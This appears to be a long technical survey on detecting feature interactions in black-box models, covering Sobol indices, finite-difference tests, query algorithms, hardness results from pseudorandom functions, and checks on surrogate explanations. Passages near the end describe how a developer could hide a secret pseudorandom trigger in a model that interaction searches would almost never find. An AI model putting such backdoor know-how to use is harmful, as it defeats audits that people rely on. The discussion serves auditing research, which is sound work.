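To explain a model over a whole table, the simplest option is to cut each numerical column into bins. Koriche and Bounia split each one at its median and trained their networks on the resulting two-valued data. If a model takes the raw numbers instead, binning replaces the model with its average over each combination of bins, and this average can lack an interaction that the model has.

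Suppose a model computes f(u, w) = u²w, where u and w are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Splitting both at the median gives these averages:

| | w below 0 | w above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| u below 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| u above 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 |

The effect of w is the same in both rows, so the split misses the interaction, which accounts for 44 percent of the variance of f. This happens because f depends on how far u is from the middle, just as very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous.

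Four equal bins per feature preserve more of the interaction than two. The average of u² is 0.08 in the two middle bins and 0.58 in the two outer ones, and the binned function keeps about two thirds of the interaction's variance. But the sample size in Koriche and Bounia's search grows as c²ᵏ for c bins and explanations of k features, so going from two bins to four multiplies it by 16 for pairs and by 64 for triples.

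Binning independent features can hide an interaction but can't create one, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An interaction in the binned function is therefore real, but finding none is only weak evidence that the original function has none.

### Polynomials and sines in place of parities

We can keep the raw values if we replace the parity functions with perpendicular functions of a continuous variable. For a feature that is uniform between −1 and 1, one such family starts with

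φ₀(u) = 1, φ₁(u) = √3 u and φ₂(u) = (√5/2)(3u² − 1),

and continues with one polynomial of each higher degree. Products of these functions over independent features form a basis, as they did for features with a few values. In this basis, f has just two nonzero coefficients, 0.19 on φ₁(w) and 0.17 on φ₂(u)φ₁(w), and the interaction is intact.

However, each feature now has infinitely many basis functions, so a search must stop at some degree. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) explains that smooth functions have small coefficients on rapidly oscillating sines and cosines, so cutting off the high frequencies loses little. Functions with jumps are harder to truncate. For example, the product of the signs of u and w, the kind of step that a decision tree computes, has 56 percent of its weight on its largest polynomial coefficient and the rest spread over infinitely many others.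 The choice of basis matters even for smooth functions, since u² needs two of the polynomials above but infinitely many cosines.

### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

The functional ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance) avoids choosing a basis. It writes a function as a sum with one component for each set of features:

f(x) = g_∅ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

To compute the component of a set S, let f_V(x) be the average output when the features in V have their values from x and the others are random. Then

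g_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|V|) f_V(x), summed over all subsets V of S.

The average output of f = u²w is 0. It stays at 0 when only u is fixed and becomes w/3 when only w is fixed. The only nonzero components are therefore g_w = w/3 and g_uw = u²w − w/3 = (u² − 1/3)w.

When the features are independent, each component averages to 0 over any one of its features, so the components are perpendicular and their variances add up to the variance of f. Here the variances are 1/27 for g_w and 4/135 for g_uw, which sum to 1/15. Dividing each by the total gives the Sobol indices, 0.56 for {w} and 0.44 for {u, w}.

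Sobol indices generalise squared Fourier coefficients. In any basis made of products, g_S is the sum of all the terms that involve exactly the features in S, so its variance is the sum of their squared coefficients. With fair ±1 features, the only such term is f̂(S)χ_S(x), and the Sobol index is f̂(S)² divided by the variance. The bound on the number of heavy coefficients also applies to Sobol indices, because they add up to 1 and so at most 1/τ sets can have an index of τ or more, whatever the number of features. A threshold on Sobol indices also solves the problem that, for columns such as colour, a search could find an interaction in one basis and miss it in another.

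The asker can estimate the Sobol index of a given set S from pairs of inputs that agree on S and are otherwise random, as in Koriche and Bounia's error rate. The covariance of the two outputs also includes the contributions of S's subsets, so for a pair of features we subtract the same quantity for each feature alone. These queries measure a chosen set but don't identify which sets to choose. Heidari and Khardon remark in *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* that decompositions of this kind don't provide a basis, which makes their use for learning unclear. A Sobol index also doesn't give the sign or shape of the effect, so the asker needs the component itself to see how u changes the effect of w.

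### A finite-difference test for one pair

Four queries can prove that two features interact. Keep all other features fixed, and move u from 0.2 to 0.6 and w from 0.5 to 0.9:

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| u = 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.324 |

The second-order difference is 0.324 − 0.180 − 0.036 + 0.020 = 0.128. A model with no term that combines u and w always gives a difference of 0, so these two features interact. Dividing by the two step sizes gives 0.128/(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.8. This estimates the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂u∂w, which is 2u and equals 0.8 at the midpoint.

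A result of 0 is much weaker evidence. For example, if u moves from −0.4 to 0.4, u² is the same at both ends, so the difference is 0. According to *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026), two features interact if and only if the square of their mixed derivative has a positive average over the inputs. The asker therefore has to repeat the test at several points.

The step size matters as well. If a provider rounds outputs to three decimals, the four rounding errors can add up to 0.002. This changes the estimated derivative by up to 0.0125 with steps of 0.4, but by up to 20 with steps of 0.01. Tiny steps also fail on many trained models. The output of a decision tree is constant between its splits, and a network of ReLU units, which output either 0 or a linear function of their inputs, is piecewise linear. The mixed derivative of either model is therefore 0 almost everywhere, even when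 the features interact. Larger steps can cross the boundaries between pieces and reveal the interaction.

### Query algorithms for continuous functions

Smoothness alone doesn't make the search feasible. *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (Tyagi and Vybiral, 2018) cites a proof that approximating an infinitely differentiable function of n features at every input can take on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For 100 features, that is about 10¹⁵. The algorithms that avoid this exponential growth assume that the function also has a simple structure.

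DeVore, Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2009), in *Approximation of Functions of Few Variables in High Dimensions*, assume that only ℓ of the n features matter. Their method is easiest to follow when ℓ = 1 and features range from 0 to 1:

1. Set all features to the same value and query the model at 0, 1/L, 2/L, …, 1.
2. Find two neighbouring values, a and b, at which the outputs differ.
3. Number the features in binary. For each binary digit, set every feature with a 0 in that position to a and every feature with a 1 to b, and query the model.

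Each answer in step 3 matches the output for either a or b, so it gives one binary digit of the relevant feature's index. With 1,000 features and L = 10, the method needs 11 + 10 = 21 queries, and the answers from step 1 already show the shape of the function. A modified version works when the function is only close to a function of one feature. Its error is at most a constant times the distance between the two functions, plus the error from the grid.

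For larger ℓ, the algorithm divides the features into ℓ groups and changes the features in each group together. It tries enough groupings that one of them puts every relevant feature in a different group. This takes about L^ℓ log₂ n queries, times a factor that depends only on ℓ, and the output can be off by an amount proportional to 1/L. With L = 10, this is practical for three or four relevant features but not for ten. The algorithm also identifies only the relevant features, not the interactions among them.

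Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions*, look for interactions directly. They assume that the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one or two features, with k relevant features, each interacting with at most ρ others. The table of mixed derivatives then has few nonzero entries per row. To find these entries, the algorithm first estimates the first derivatives. It moves all features at once by small steps with random signs, so each pair of queries gives a randomly signed sum of the first derivatives. Compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering sparse lists from few such sums, identifies the nonzero ones. Comparing the first derivatives at neighbouring points gives the mixed derivatives.

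On the order of kρ(log n)³ queries are enough to recover all the relevant features and pairs when the answers are exact. The guarantee requires that the terms have three continuous derivatives and that each pair's mixed derivative exceed a known threshold over a region of some minimum size. When the answers contain random errors, the number of queries rises to the order of ρ⁵k²(log n)⁴. In simulations with up to 1,000 features, recovery took roughly 100 times as many queries with noisy answers as with exact ones.

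The constants are large. For 1,000 features and two interacting pairs, Tyagi and colleagues' settings require about 2.3 million exact queries. Testing every pair at the same 108 points would take 54 million. But their first test function has interactions such as 4x₃x₄, whose mixed derivative is the same everywhere, so testing every pair at a single point would need only 500,501. The method saves queries when interactions are visible only in some regions, or when there are many more features.

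Tyagi and Vybiral remove the need for derivatives and allow interactions of any size. For pairs, their algorithm divides the features into two groups and splits each group at random into two halves. Each of its four queries keeps one half of each group and sets all other features to 0. Adding the four answers with suitable signs leaves only the interactions between pairs with one feature in each group, each multiplied by a random sign. Compressed sensing then finds the pairs. Because the other features are set to 0, the algorithm measures Möbius coefficients with a baseline of 0, which they call the anchored ANOVA decomposition.

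The number of queries needed to find interacting pairs is proportional to the number of such pairs, up to factors logarithmic in n, and small bounded errors in the answers don't increase it. For larger sets, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of interactions and exponentially with their size. The proof also assumes that no feature belongs to interactions of different sizes, which is a strong assumption for trained models, since Kang and colleagues observed that strong pairs and strong triples tend to share words.

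Other algorithms find a few directions instead of a few features. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) studies functions g(Ax), where A turns the n features into k weighted sums. Under smoothness conditions on g, its algorithms approximate these functions in time polynomial in n. This approach suits models in which every feature matters a little. For example, (x₁ + … + xₙ)²/n depends on a single direction, the sum of the features, although all pairs interact equally and weakly.

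*Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) extends this idea to classifiers on independent, normally distributed inputs. The goal is to predict nearly as well as the best classifier that depends on at most k directions, even if the queried model depends on more. The algorithm uses a number of queries polynomial in n/ε, where ε is the allowed extra error, but it also needs random examples, whose number can grow exponentially as ε shrinks. Both methods produce weighted sums that may include every feature, so they describe a model compactly without identifying a small set of interacting inputs.

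### Why correlation breaks the Fourier expansion

Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 equally often but agree in 90 percent of inputs. The average of x₁x₂ is then 0.8 instead of 0, so the parity functions of {1} and {2} are no longer orthogonal. If a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, estimating its coefficients by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the data gives 1 for {1} and 0.8 for {2}. Their squares sum to 1.64, but the mean square of the output is 1, so Parseval's identity fails, and so does the limit on the number of heavy sets. With 100 columns that each agree with x₁ this often, a threshold of 0.8 would return all of them.

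Someone who chooses the query inputs can avoid this by drawing each feature independently. The Fourier guarantees then hold, but they describe the model on combinations that may never occur, such as people both over 31 and under 25 in the COMPAS example. Functional ANOVA has a version for correlated features, which weights its averages by the joint distribution of the data. The variances of its components no longer add up to the total variance, because the components can be correlated.

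### Tree search on a Bayesian network

Heidari and Khardon restore orthogonality by changing the basis. They describe the data with a Bayesian network, which puts the features in an order and gives the probabilities of each one in terms of a few earlier features, called its parents. The basis function of a feature is its value minus its expected value given its parents, divided by its standard deviation given its parents. In the example, if feature 1 is the parent of feature 2, the two functions are

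φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6.

The average of φ₁φ₂ is (0.8 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0, so φ₁ and φ₂ are perpendicular. Products of these functions form a basis for any distribution over binary features, and Parseval's identity holds again.

The tree search needs only a small change. For each pair of queries, it keeps the earlier features fixed and draws the later ones twice, in the network's order, from their probabilities given their parents. Sampling in this order is easy, whereas sampling parents given their children can be computationally hard. Both guarantees of the tree search then hold for coefficients in the new basis. The theorem is stated for Boolean functions, but its proof uses only the bound |f| ≤ 1, so the result also holds for real-valued scores in that range. Both inputs in each pair follow the joint distribution, so the search avoids impossible inputs if the network captures the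 rules linking the columns.

However, a heavy coefficient in this basis need not correspond to an interaction in the model. A model that outputs x₂ has the expansion 0.8φ₁ + 0.6φ₂, so feature 1 has the larger coefficient even though the output does not depend on it. If we make feature 2 the parent in the network instead, the same model has a single coefficient, on feature 2. The basis can also produce false interactions. Suppose features 1 and 2 are independent and a third feature equals x₁x₂ in 90 percent of inputs. A model that outputs only x₃ then has a coefficient of 0.8 on {1,2}. As with conditional replacement, the coefficients reflect both the model and the dependence among features in the data.

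This matters less for Heidari and Khardon's own goal, which is to learn decision trees and DNF formulas that predict accurately. There the obstacle is L, the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1 for an AND of fair, independent features. Suppose instead that each feature has at most one parent, which shifts its mean and its standard deviation by at most α < 0.5 (with values coded as 0 and 1). For an AND of d features, they prove that

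L ≤ ((2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α))²ᵈ.

For α = 0.25 and d = 3, the bound on L is 729. The threshold θ must shrink by a factor of L and the number of queries grows as 1/θ⁴, so the guarantee would require about 280 billion times as many queries as with L = 1. The increase is much smaller if all features are independent once k of them are known. In that case, L is at most 2^((k+d)/2), which is 16 for k = 5 and d = 3.

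Strong dependence can make the problem far worse. Heidari and Khardon construct chains of features in which L grows at least as fast as 1.2ⁿ, even for a model that outputs a single feature. If a feature can have two parents, L can grow exponentially even when every shift in the mean is below 0.49.

The network doesn't have to be known in advance if every feature has at most one parent and the shifts are small. In that case, a variant of the Chow-Liu algorithm, which links the features that carry the most information about each other, learns a suitable network from a polynomial number of random examples.

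### Surrogates for numerical tables

*SAILS* handles numerical features by fitting surrogate models to changes in the output. To study one feature, Heiß and colleagues split its range into intervals. For each data row, they query the model with that feature set to each end of the row's interval and all other values unchanged, then divide the difference in output by the interval's width. If the feature interacts with no others, the result is the same for every row in an interval, so any variation must come from interactions. They fit a generalised additive model, a sum of one smooth curve per feature, to these results to find which other features explain the variation.

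For u²w, the result is (0.36 − 0.16)w/0.2 = w over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and −w over the interval from −0.6 to −0.4. The method therefore finds the interaction that a median split misses, and the change of slope shows how u alters the effect of w. *SAILS* uses such comparisons to sort interactions into those that are linear in the chosen feature, those that are a product of one function per feature, and those that are neither, such as sin(πx₁x₃).

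Each feature studied takes two queries per row, so 1,000 rows and 20 features take 40,000 queries, however many pairs interact. The inputs also stay close to real rows, because only one value changes, and only within its interval. But a heuristic determines which curves count as significant, because the usual statistical tests assume random errors that a deterministic model doesn't have. Strong correlation can also make *SAILS* misclassify the form of an interaction, because the centre of each curve then shifts from interval to interval.

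More fundamentally, the surrogate covers only pairs of features. If a model outputs x₁x₂x₃ and the features are independent and centred on 0, the changes for feature 1 equal x₂x₃, which no sum of separate curves can fit. Heiß and colleagues therefore recommend checking the fit of each surrogate. A low R² can indicate an interaction among more than two features, but it doesn't identify which features are involved.

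### Guarantees by type of input

| Input | What holds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-hide masks on any features | All Fourier guarantees for the value function | One row and one way of replacing values |
| Independent features with a few values | The tree search finds every heavy coefficient | Cost grows with the number of values |
| Independent numerical features in bins | The same guarantee for the binned function | Interactions can vanish within bins |
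| Independent numerical features, raw values | At most 1/τ sets have a Sobol index of τ or more | The bound doesn't show which sets to check |
| Smooth functions with few relevant features or pairs | Exact recovery from a number of queries that grows with powers of log n | Trained models rarely have this structure |
| Dependent binary features with a known network | The tree search finds every heavy coefficient in the network's basis | Coefficients can fall on features the model ignores |
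| Dependent numerical features | *SAILS* and similar heuristics | No guarantee of finding every interaction |

Most real datasets have correlated columns of both numbers and categories, so they belong in the last row. Koriche and Bounia describe extending their explanations to Bayesian networks over multi-valued features as an open problem. Until someone solves it, anyone with such a dataset has to choose between a guarantee that holds for artificially independent inputs and a heuristic that stays closer to the data.

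## How many queries are needed, and when no number suffices

The Fourier guarantees hold for keep-or-hide masks whatever the data look like, so masks are the fairest setting for comparing query counts. Suppose a text has 100 words, the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and we want to find every Fourier coefficient of at least 0.1 in absolute value. We accept a 1 percent chance of failure and assume, as before, 100 model runs a second.

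### One budget for 100 features

| Method | Model runs | Time | What the asker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming one five-word set from yes-or-no answers | at least 27 | – | A lower limit, not a method |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget tested | 5,315 | 53 seconds | A surrogate, with no guarantee in advance |
| SPEX, standard settings | 31,488 | 5 minutes | A surrogate, with no guarantee in advance |
| Averages over random masks | 75,000 | 13 minutes | Every heavy coefficient on up to five words |
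| Tree search, shared queries | 1.1 billion | 4 months | Every heavy coefficient on any number of words |
| Tree search as Koriche and Bounia run it | at least 34 billion | 11 years | Every heavy coefficient on any number of words |
| All masks | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | – | Every coefficient exactly |

At least 27 yes-or-no answers are needed to guarantee identifying an unknown set of five among 100 words, because there are about 75 million such sets and 26 answers can distinguish only about 67 million. If the model computes a single parity of at most five words and its answers are exact, a BCH code of the kind SPEX uses comes close to this minimum, with 35 masks whose answers identify the set.

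Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with up to 8n log₂ n masks, which is about 5,315 for n = 100. They offer this rule only as a heuristic, and it assumes that the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n.

Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Kang and colleagues' approximate formula gives 17,700 with a natural logarithm and 25,500 with a base-2 logarithm. The table uses the exact count from the section on SPEX.

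The fourth row uses the formula for averages over random masks from the section on surrogates. There are 79 million sets of at most five words, so the formula gives (32/0.01) × ln(2 × 79 million/0.01), or about 75,000 queries. Computing all the averages takes about six trillion additions, which is feasible for a text of this length.

The formula in the tree search section gives a total of 1.1 billion queries, assuming that all groups at one level share their queries. Koriche and Bounia instead estimate each group separately, using medians of block averages. With their constants, one estimate takes 133 blocks of 640,000 pairs, or 170 million queries. If one group remains at each of the 100 levels, the search makes 200 estimates and uses 34 billion queries. In the worst case, 400 groups remain at each level and the total is about 14 trillion queries.

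The tree search needs millions of times more queries than ProxySPEX, but only the tree search is guaranteed to succeed, even on functions designed to defeat it, so this ratio does not measure their relative efficiency. Much of the tree search's query count also comes from the particular algorithm. The improved version from 2004 gives the same guarantee with on the order of 100,000 queries here, times an unspecified constant. If we only want sets of up to five words, 75,000 random masks provide a full guarantee with little more than twice as many queries as SPEX.

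### A limit for noisy answers

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, look for a number of queries below which every method must fail. They treat querying as communication over a noisy line. The message is the set of features that matter, and each model run transmits a little information about it. In their main model, the output is

Y = z₁φ₁ + … + zₙφₙ + noise,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is hidden, and only k of the effects φᵢ are nonzero. Naming those k features takes log₂ C(n,k) bits, or roughly k log₂(n/k). If one answer conveys at most c bits, the asker needs more than

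(k/c) log₂(n/k) queries.

With fewer queries than this limit, more computing power doesn't help. If identifying the right set keeps requiring more than c bits per query as the problem grows, the probability of success falls exponentially towards 0. Information theorists call this result a strong converse.

For normally distributed noise, c is at most ½ log₂(1 + r), where r is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. If the variances are equal, one answer conveys at most half a bit, so finding five features among 100 takes at least 53 queries. If the noise has 100 times the variance of the signal, the minimum is about 3,600 queries.

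The model contains only single-feature effects, but we can extend the calculation by treating each candidate set as a feature. ProxySPEX typically keeps about 200 coefficients, and choosing 200 sets from 79 million takes about 4,000 bits. Suppose these sets explain three quarters of the variance and the rest behaves like independent noise. Then r is 3, each answer conveys at most one bit, and identifying the sets takes at least about 4,000 queries. ProxySPEX's 5,315 queries are surprisingly close to this bound. However, if large interactions usually contain smaller ones, the sets are easier to predict and identifying them takes fewer bits.

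To compare real methods with the limit, Karakaya and Ercetin simulated 12 features of which two mattered, which leaves 66 possible pairs, or about six bits. The best possible decoder, which fits a regression to each pair and picks the one with the smallest error, began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. The LASSO needed more queries, and ordinary regression on all 12 features needed more still. Karakaya and Ercetin plot this gap but don't quantify it. The gap is unknown for realistic problems, since nobody can run the best decoder on every choice of 200 sets from 79 million.

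The limit depends on the noise being independent from one query to the next. If a model always returns the same exact output for the same mask, there is no such noise, c has no upper bound, and the limit disappears. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore also count the model's departure from a linear formula as noise, and assume it is normally distributed because this is the worst case. But the worst case gives the least information an answer might convey, and proving that every method fails requires knowing the most it might convey. For a nonlinear model, the formula for the number of queries can therefore give a higher number than necessary.

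In one of their experiments, they removed the random noise and added products of pairs of features to the output. Both linear methods then kept making errors, even when the products were weak compared with the linear part. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret this as a limit of the channel. But the products they treat as interference are the interactions that an interaction search tries to find, and a regression that includes pairs could fit them with enough masks.

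### A function that is zero almost everywhere

Suppose a function of n features outputs 1 on one secret mask and 0 on all others. Each query rules out one mask, so the chance of finding the secret one within q queries is at most q/2ⁿ. For 100 features and 34 billion queries, that is about 3 in 10²⁰. This argument needs no unproven assumption and applies to every method, regardless of computing power.

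The tree search's guarantee holds even here. As with a long AND, every Fourier coefficient is tiny (1/2¹⁰⁰ in absolute value), so the correct list of heavy coefficients is empty.

The number of queries needed to explain a model depends largely on where the exception lies. If it is the unmasked input, the first query finds it, and hiding each word in turn shows which words it depends on. If the exception is a five-word trigger phrase that appears in the text, one random mask in 32 keeps the whole phrase. But if the trigger words are not in the text, no mask can reveal them, because masks only remove words. Finding them would require trying new inputs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences. An explanation of a harmless input is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a trigger.

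### Networks that look random

Pseudorandom functions, which come from cryptography, are a different obstacle. Such a function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are coin flips, even by querying it on chosen inputs. No efficient learner can predict its outputs on new inputs noticeably better than chance, because those predictions would distinguish it from coin flips.

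Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, trace this argument to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 and extend it to networks with real-valued inputs. The extension isn't automatic, because an asker who can send any number, and not only 0 or 1, might learn more from each query. Their construction prevents this in three steps:

1. The first layer rounds each input to 0 or 1. A ReLU network can't jump between values, so near the boundary its output passes through the values in between.
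2. The next layers compute the pseudorandom function F of the rounded inputs.
3. A separate part of the network computes a penalty that is 0 away from the boundary and at least 1 wherever the rounding is incomplete. The network outputs F minus the penalty, or 0 if that is negative.

The asker can compute the penalty without querying the network, so from a query with real numbers the asker learns only the value of F on the rounded inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that no efficient learner can predict all such networks with a mean squared error of 1/16 on normally distributed inputs. For comparison, always guessing ½ gives an error of about 1/4.

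This result needs one of two assumptions. The first, Decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH), is that for an element g of certain finite groups, no efficient algorithm given g, gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. The second is that no efficient algorithm can solve Learning with Errors (LWE), a relative of the noisy parity problem in which the linear equations are modulo a number larger than 2 and each has a small error. Networks with six hidden layers are already hard to learn under DDH, while under LWE the number of layers is an unspecified constant.

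The obstacle is computation, so more queries would not help. If the key has 256 bits, about 300 yes-or-no answers usually contain enough information to identify it, but no known method can extract the key from them in a reasonable time. The secret mask in the previous example is the opposite case, since it is trivial to recognise but takes too many queries to find.

The guarantee of the tree search holds despite both obstacles. A pseudorandom function cannot have a coefficient of 0.1, because the search would find it and the corresponding parity would predict the output better than chance. The search therefore correctly returns an empty list, but this does not help explain the network.

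Very shallow networks are easier. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. It also describes later work that handles two hidden layers under extra conditions.

Methods that rely on random masks, such as ProxySPEX, face stronger limits because they can't choose informative inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from uniformly random bits if Learning with Rounding is hard. That problem is a variant of Learning with Errors (LWE) that replaces random errors with rounding. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves similar results by assuming that some pseudorandom generators remain secure against polynomial-time attacks even though each output bit depends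 on only a constant number of input bits.

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) examines whether learning is easier when inputs lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, as real data may. If the only restriction is a bound on curvature, the surface can wind through so much of the space that learning stays hard. Learning becomes easy if a polynomial number of samples can cover the surface, because the learner can copy the answer for the nearest sample. Random masks don't meet this condition because they are spread over all 2ⁿ combinations.

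These limits all apply to predicting a network's output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that a different task, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, is hard even for networks whose interactions have a bounded size.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Many hardness results lost their support, but those above don't use the hypothesis. They assume that certain problems can't be solved in polynomial time, or even in slightly more, and a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT wouldn't solve them that fast.

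A month later, Anthropic tested the assumption about LWE in four papers on lattices, the geometric grids behind LWE. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, one paper describes a quantum algorithm that beats earlier attacks on structured lattices at sizes far larger than any in use. The other three raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* that the attack affects the structured variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE but not plain LWE. Chen and colleagues' theorem needs only plain LWE, so the attack doesn't affect it.

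DDH is a less secure assumption because a large quantum computer could break it. In early December, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, an encryption standard based on a closely related problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, connects that week's official warnings to unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic. A faster attack on one key size would not refute DDH, which concerns how the difficulty grows with key size. If DDH did fail, LWE would still imply that networks of some constant depth are hard to learn, but there would no longer be a basis for the figure of six hidden layers.

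### Are trained networks sparse and low-degree?

The networks in these proofs have weights chosen to hide a secret, and nobody expects training on ordinary data, such as film reviews, to produce such weights. Researchers who search for interactions therefore reply that trained networks are sparse and low-degree. Butler and colleagues cite proofs of both properties for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Small networks can compute pseudorandom functions, which have neither property, so each proof must add conditions on the network or its training.

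Qihan Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that networks have few large Möbius coefficients, but they assumed that there are no interactions above a certain size and that the average output rises steadily as more features become visible. An asker can check the second assumption with random masks, but not the first. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in the same year that a transformer can compute functions that are sensitive to every input, but that small changes to its weights destroy this ability. Training therefore tends to miss such functions, though a particular model may still have learned one.

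The best measurements come from models with about 20 features, because researchers can run these on every mask. As described earlier, a few thousand of about a million Möbius coefficients reproduced nearly all of the output for three such models. For longer inputs, the evidence comes from the search algorithms, which can return little besides sparse, low-degree answers. SPEX uses an error-correcting code that corrects five errors, so it rarely finds a set of more than five features. By the theorem on peeling, its 256 bins per matrix can hold only about 600 coefficients. SPEX found 82 coefficients for long film reviews, but because of these limits, this is weak evidence that the model has only about that many.

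Faithfulness is better evidence of whether a model is sparse, because it also measures what the search missed. It varies a lot between tasks, and on long DROP paragraphs SPEX left 52 percent of the variance unexplained. That variance could lie in many small coefficients, in large sets, or in a few heavy coefficients that SPEX failed to decode, and the model would be sparse only in the last case.

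The choice of tasks probably makes models look simpler than they are in general. Kang and colleagues chose datasets that require interactions, but every HotpotQA question in their tests needs at most three sentences, which favours small sets. Faithfulness was lowest on the long DROP paragraphs, where an answer can depend on many words at once. Butler and colleagues measured the direct subset rate on only 20 samples, all of which SPEX's sparse surrogate already fitted closely. Sparsity failed on Koriche and Bounia's tables with about 60 columns, where the weight was widely spread.

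The language models in these tests were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, except for GPT-4o mini, which was tested on a single trolley problem. Larger models can follow long arguments in which every step matters. If a model accepts a proof only when all 30 steps are present, its output is an AND of 30 features, which random masks almost never satisfy. The model can therefore have low degree on average even though its prediction depends on all 30 steps at once.

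Evidence about typical networks also doesn't protect against a deliberately hidden trigger. Suppose a developer takes an ordinary sparse model with 100 binary features and reverses its output whenever the last 50 features match a 50-bit pseudorandom function of the first 50, computed with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input into a trigger by changing at most 50 features, but someone without it would need about 10¹⁵ queries to find one. The reversal affects so few inputs that the model's measured sparsity, degree and faithfulness would barely change.

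## Checking the interactions that were found

The methods that are practical to run on a language model return a list of interactions without a guarantee, so users have to check it. Nobody can directly observe how the model reaches its output, so every check relies on a substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these substitutes rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Running several checks is therefore safer than relying on one.

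### Faithfulness on fresh masks

The usual first check is to draw new masks that played no part in the search, run both the model f and the surrogate h on them, and compute

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − h(x))²)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the model's output over random masks. As the section on surrogates explained, Parseval's identity limits every missed coefficient to σ√(1 − R²), which is 0.32σ at R² = 0.9. It also limits how many large ones are missing. The squares of all missed coefficients add up to at most (1 − R²)σ², so at most ten of them can reach 0.1σ.

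For small sets, the asker can do much better with the same masks by averaging (f(x) − h(x))χ_S(x) over them. With R² = 0.9 and 10,000 masks, each average has a typical error of 0.003σ. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the largest error among their averages should be about 0.02σ, so a missed pair with a coefficient of 0.05σ would stand out. If the asker adds such a pair to the surrogate, they need another set of fresh masks to compute the next R².

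A high score is weak evidence about the model's behaviour near the full input, because uniform masks hide about half the features. For the earlier model that outputs x₁ plus an AND of ten features, the surrogate x₁ scores 0.999, and there is a 38 percent chance that none of 1,000 test masks satisfies the AND. If each mask instead keeps every feature with probability 0.95, the AND holds in 60 percent of masks and the surrogate's R² drops to −0.39. The asker should therefore report a second score from masks that keep most features, and compare f and h on the unmasked input, which takes one query. The bound above doesn't apply to the second score, because the parity functions are not orthogonal under such masks. The second score can also be low even when the surrogate's errors are minor, because σ is small if hiding a few words hardly changes the output.

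### Removal tests

A removal test asks whether the surrogate can pick out the features that matter most to the actual prediction. Among all masks that hide exactly r features, it takes the mask m for which the surrogate predicts the largest change, and then runs the model on it. The score is

|f(full input) − f(m)| / |f(full input)|.

Kang et al. and Butler et al. both use this test. Finding m is a hard search problem in general, but Butler et al. turn it into an integer program that standard software solves quickly when the surrogate has few Fourier coefficients.

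The running example g = 0.8x₁x₃ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₄ shows why a good score doesn't confirm an interaction. Its output on the full input is 1.2. The pair x₁x₃ has the largest coefficient, but hiding features 1 and 3 together leaves their product at +1 and the output at 1.2. For r = 2, the test hides feature 2 and one member of the pair, which lowers the output to −1.0 and gives a score of 1.83. The score also depends on any constant offset. Adding 10 to every output would lower the score for the same removal to 0.20.

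To test a particular pair, the asker needs four runs: the full input, the input without the first feature, the input without the second, and the input without both. For g, the interaction of features 1 and 3 is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 3.2, while additive features would give 0. A set of k features takes 2ᵏ runs, or 16 for the four words in the trolley problem. This test measures the interaction with everything else visible, so the result can differ from the Fourier coefficient, which averages over all contexts. Deleting any words damages a text to some extent, so it helps to run the same test on a few random sets of the same size for comparison.

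### Planted interactions

None of these tests measures how often the search misses an interaction of a given size, but the asker can measure this by planting known interactions and checking how often the search finds them. To plant one, the asker picks a set P and a size c, then adds c·χ_P(x) to every answer already collected. The new answers are exactly what a model with an extra interaction on P would give, and they keep the small coefficients and unusual effects of masking that made the original search difficult. SPEX and ProxySPEX don't choose masks based on the answers, so the asker can rerun either on the altered answers without running the model again.

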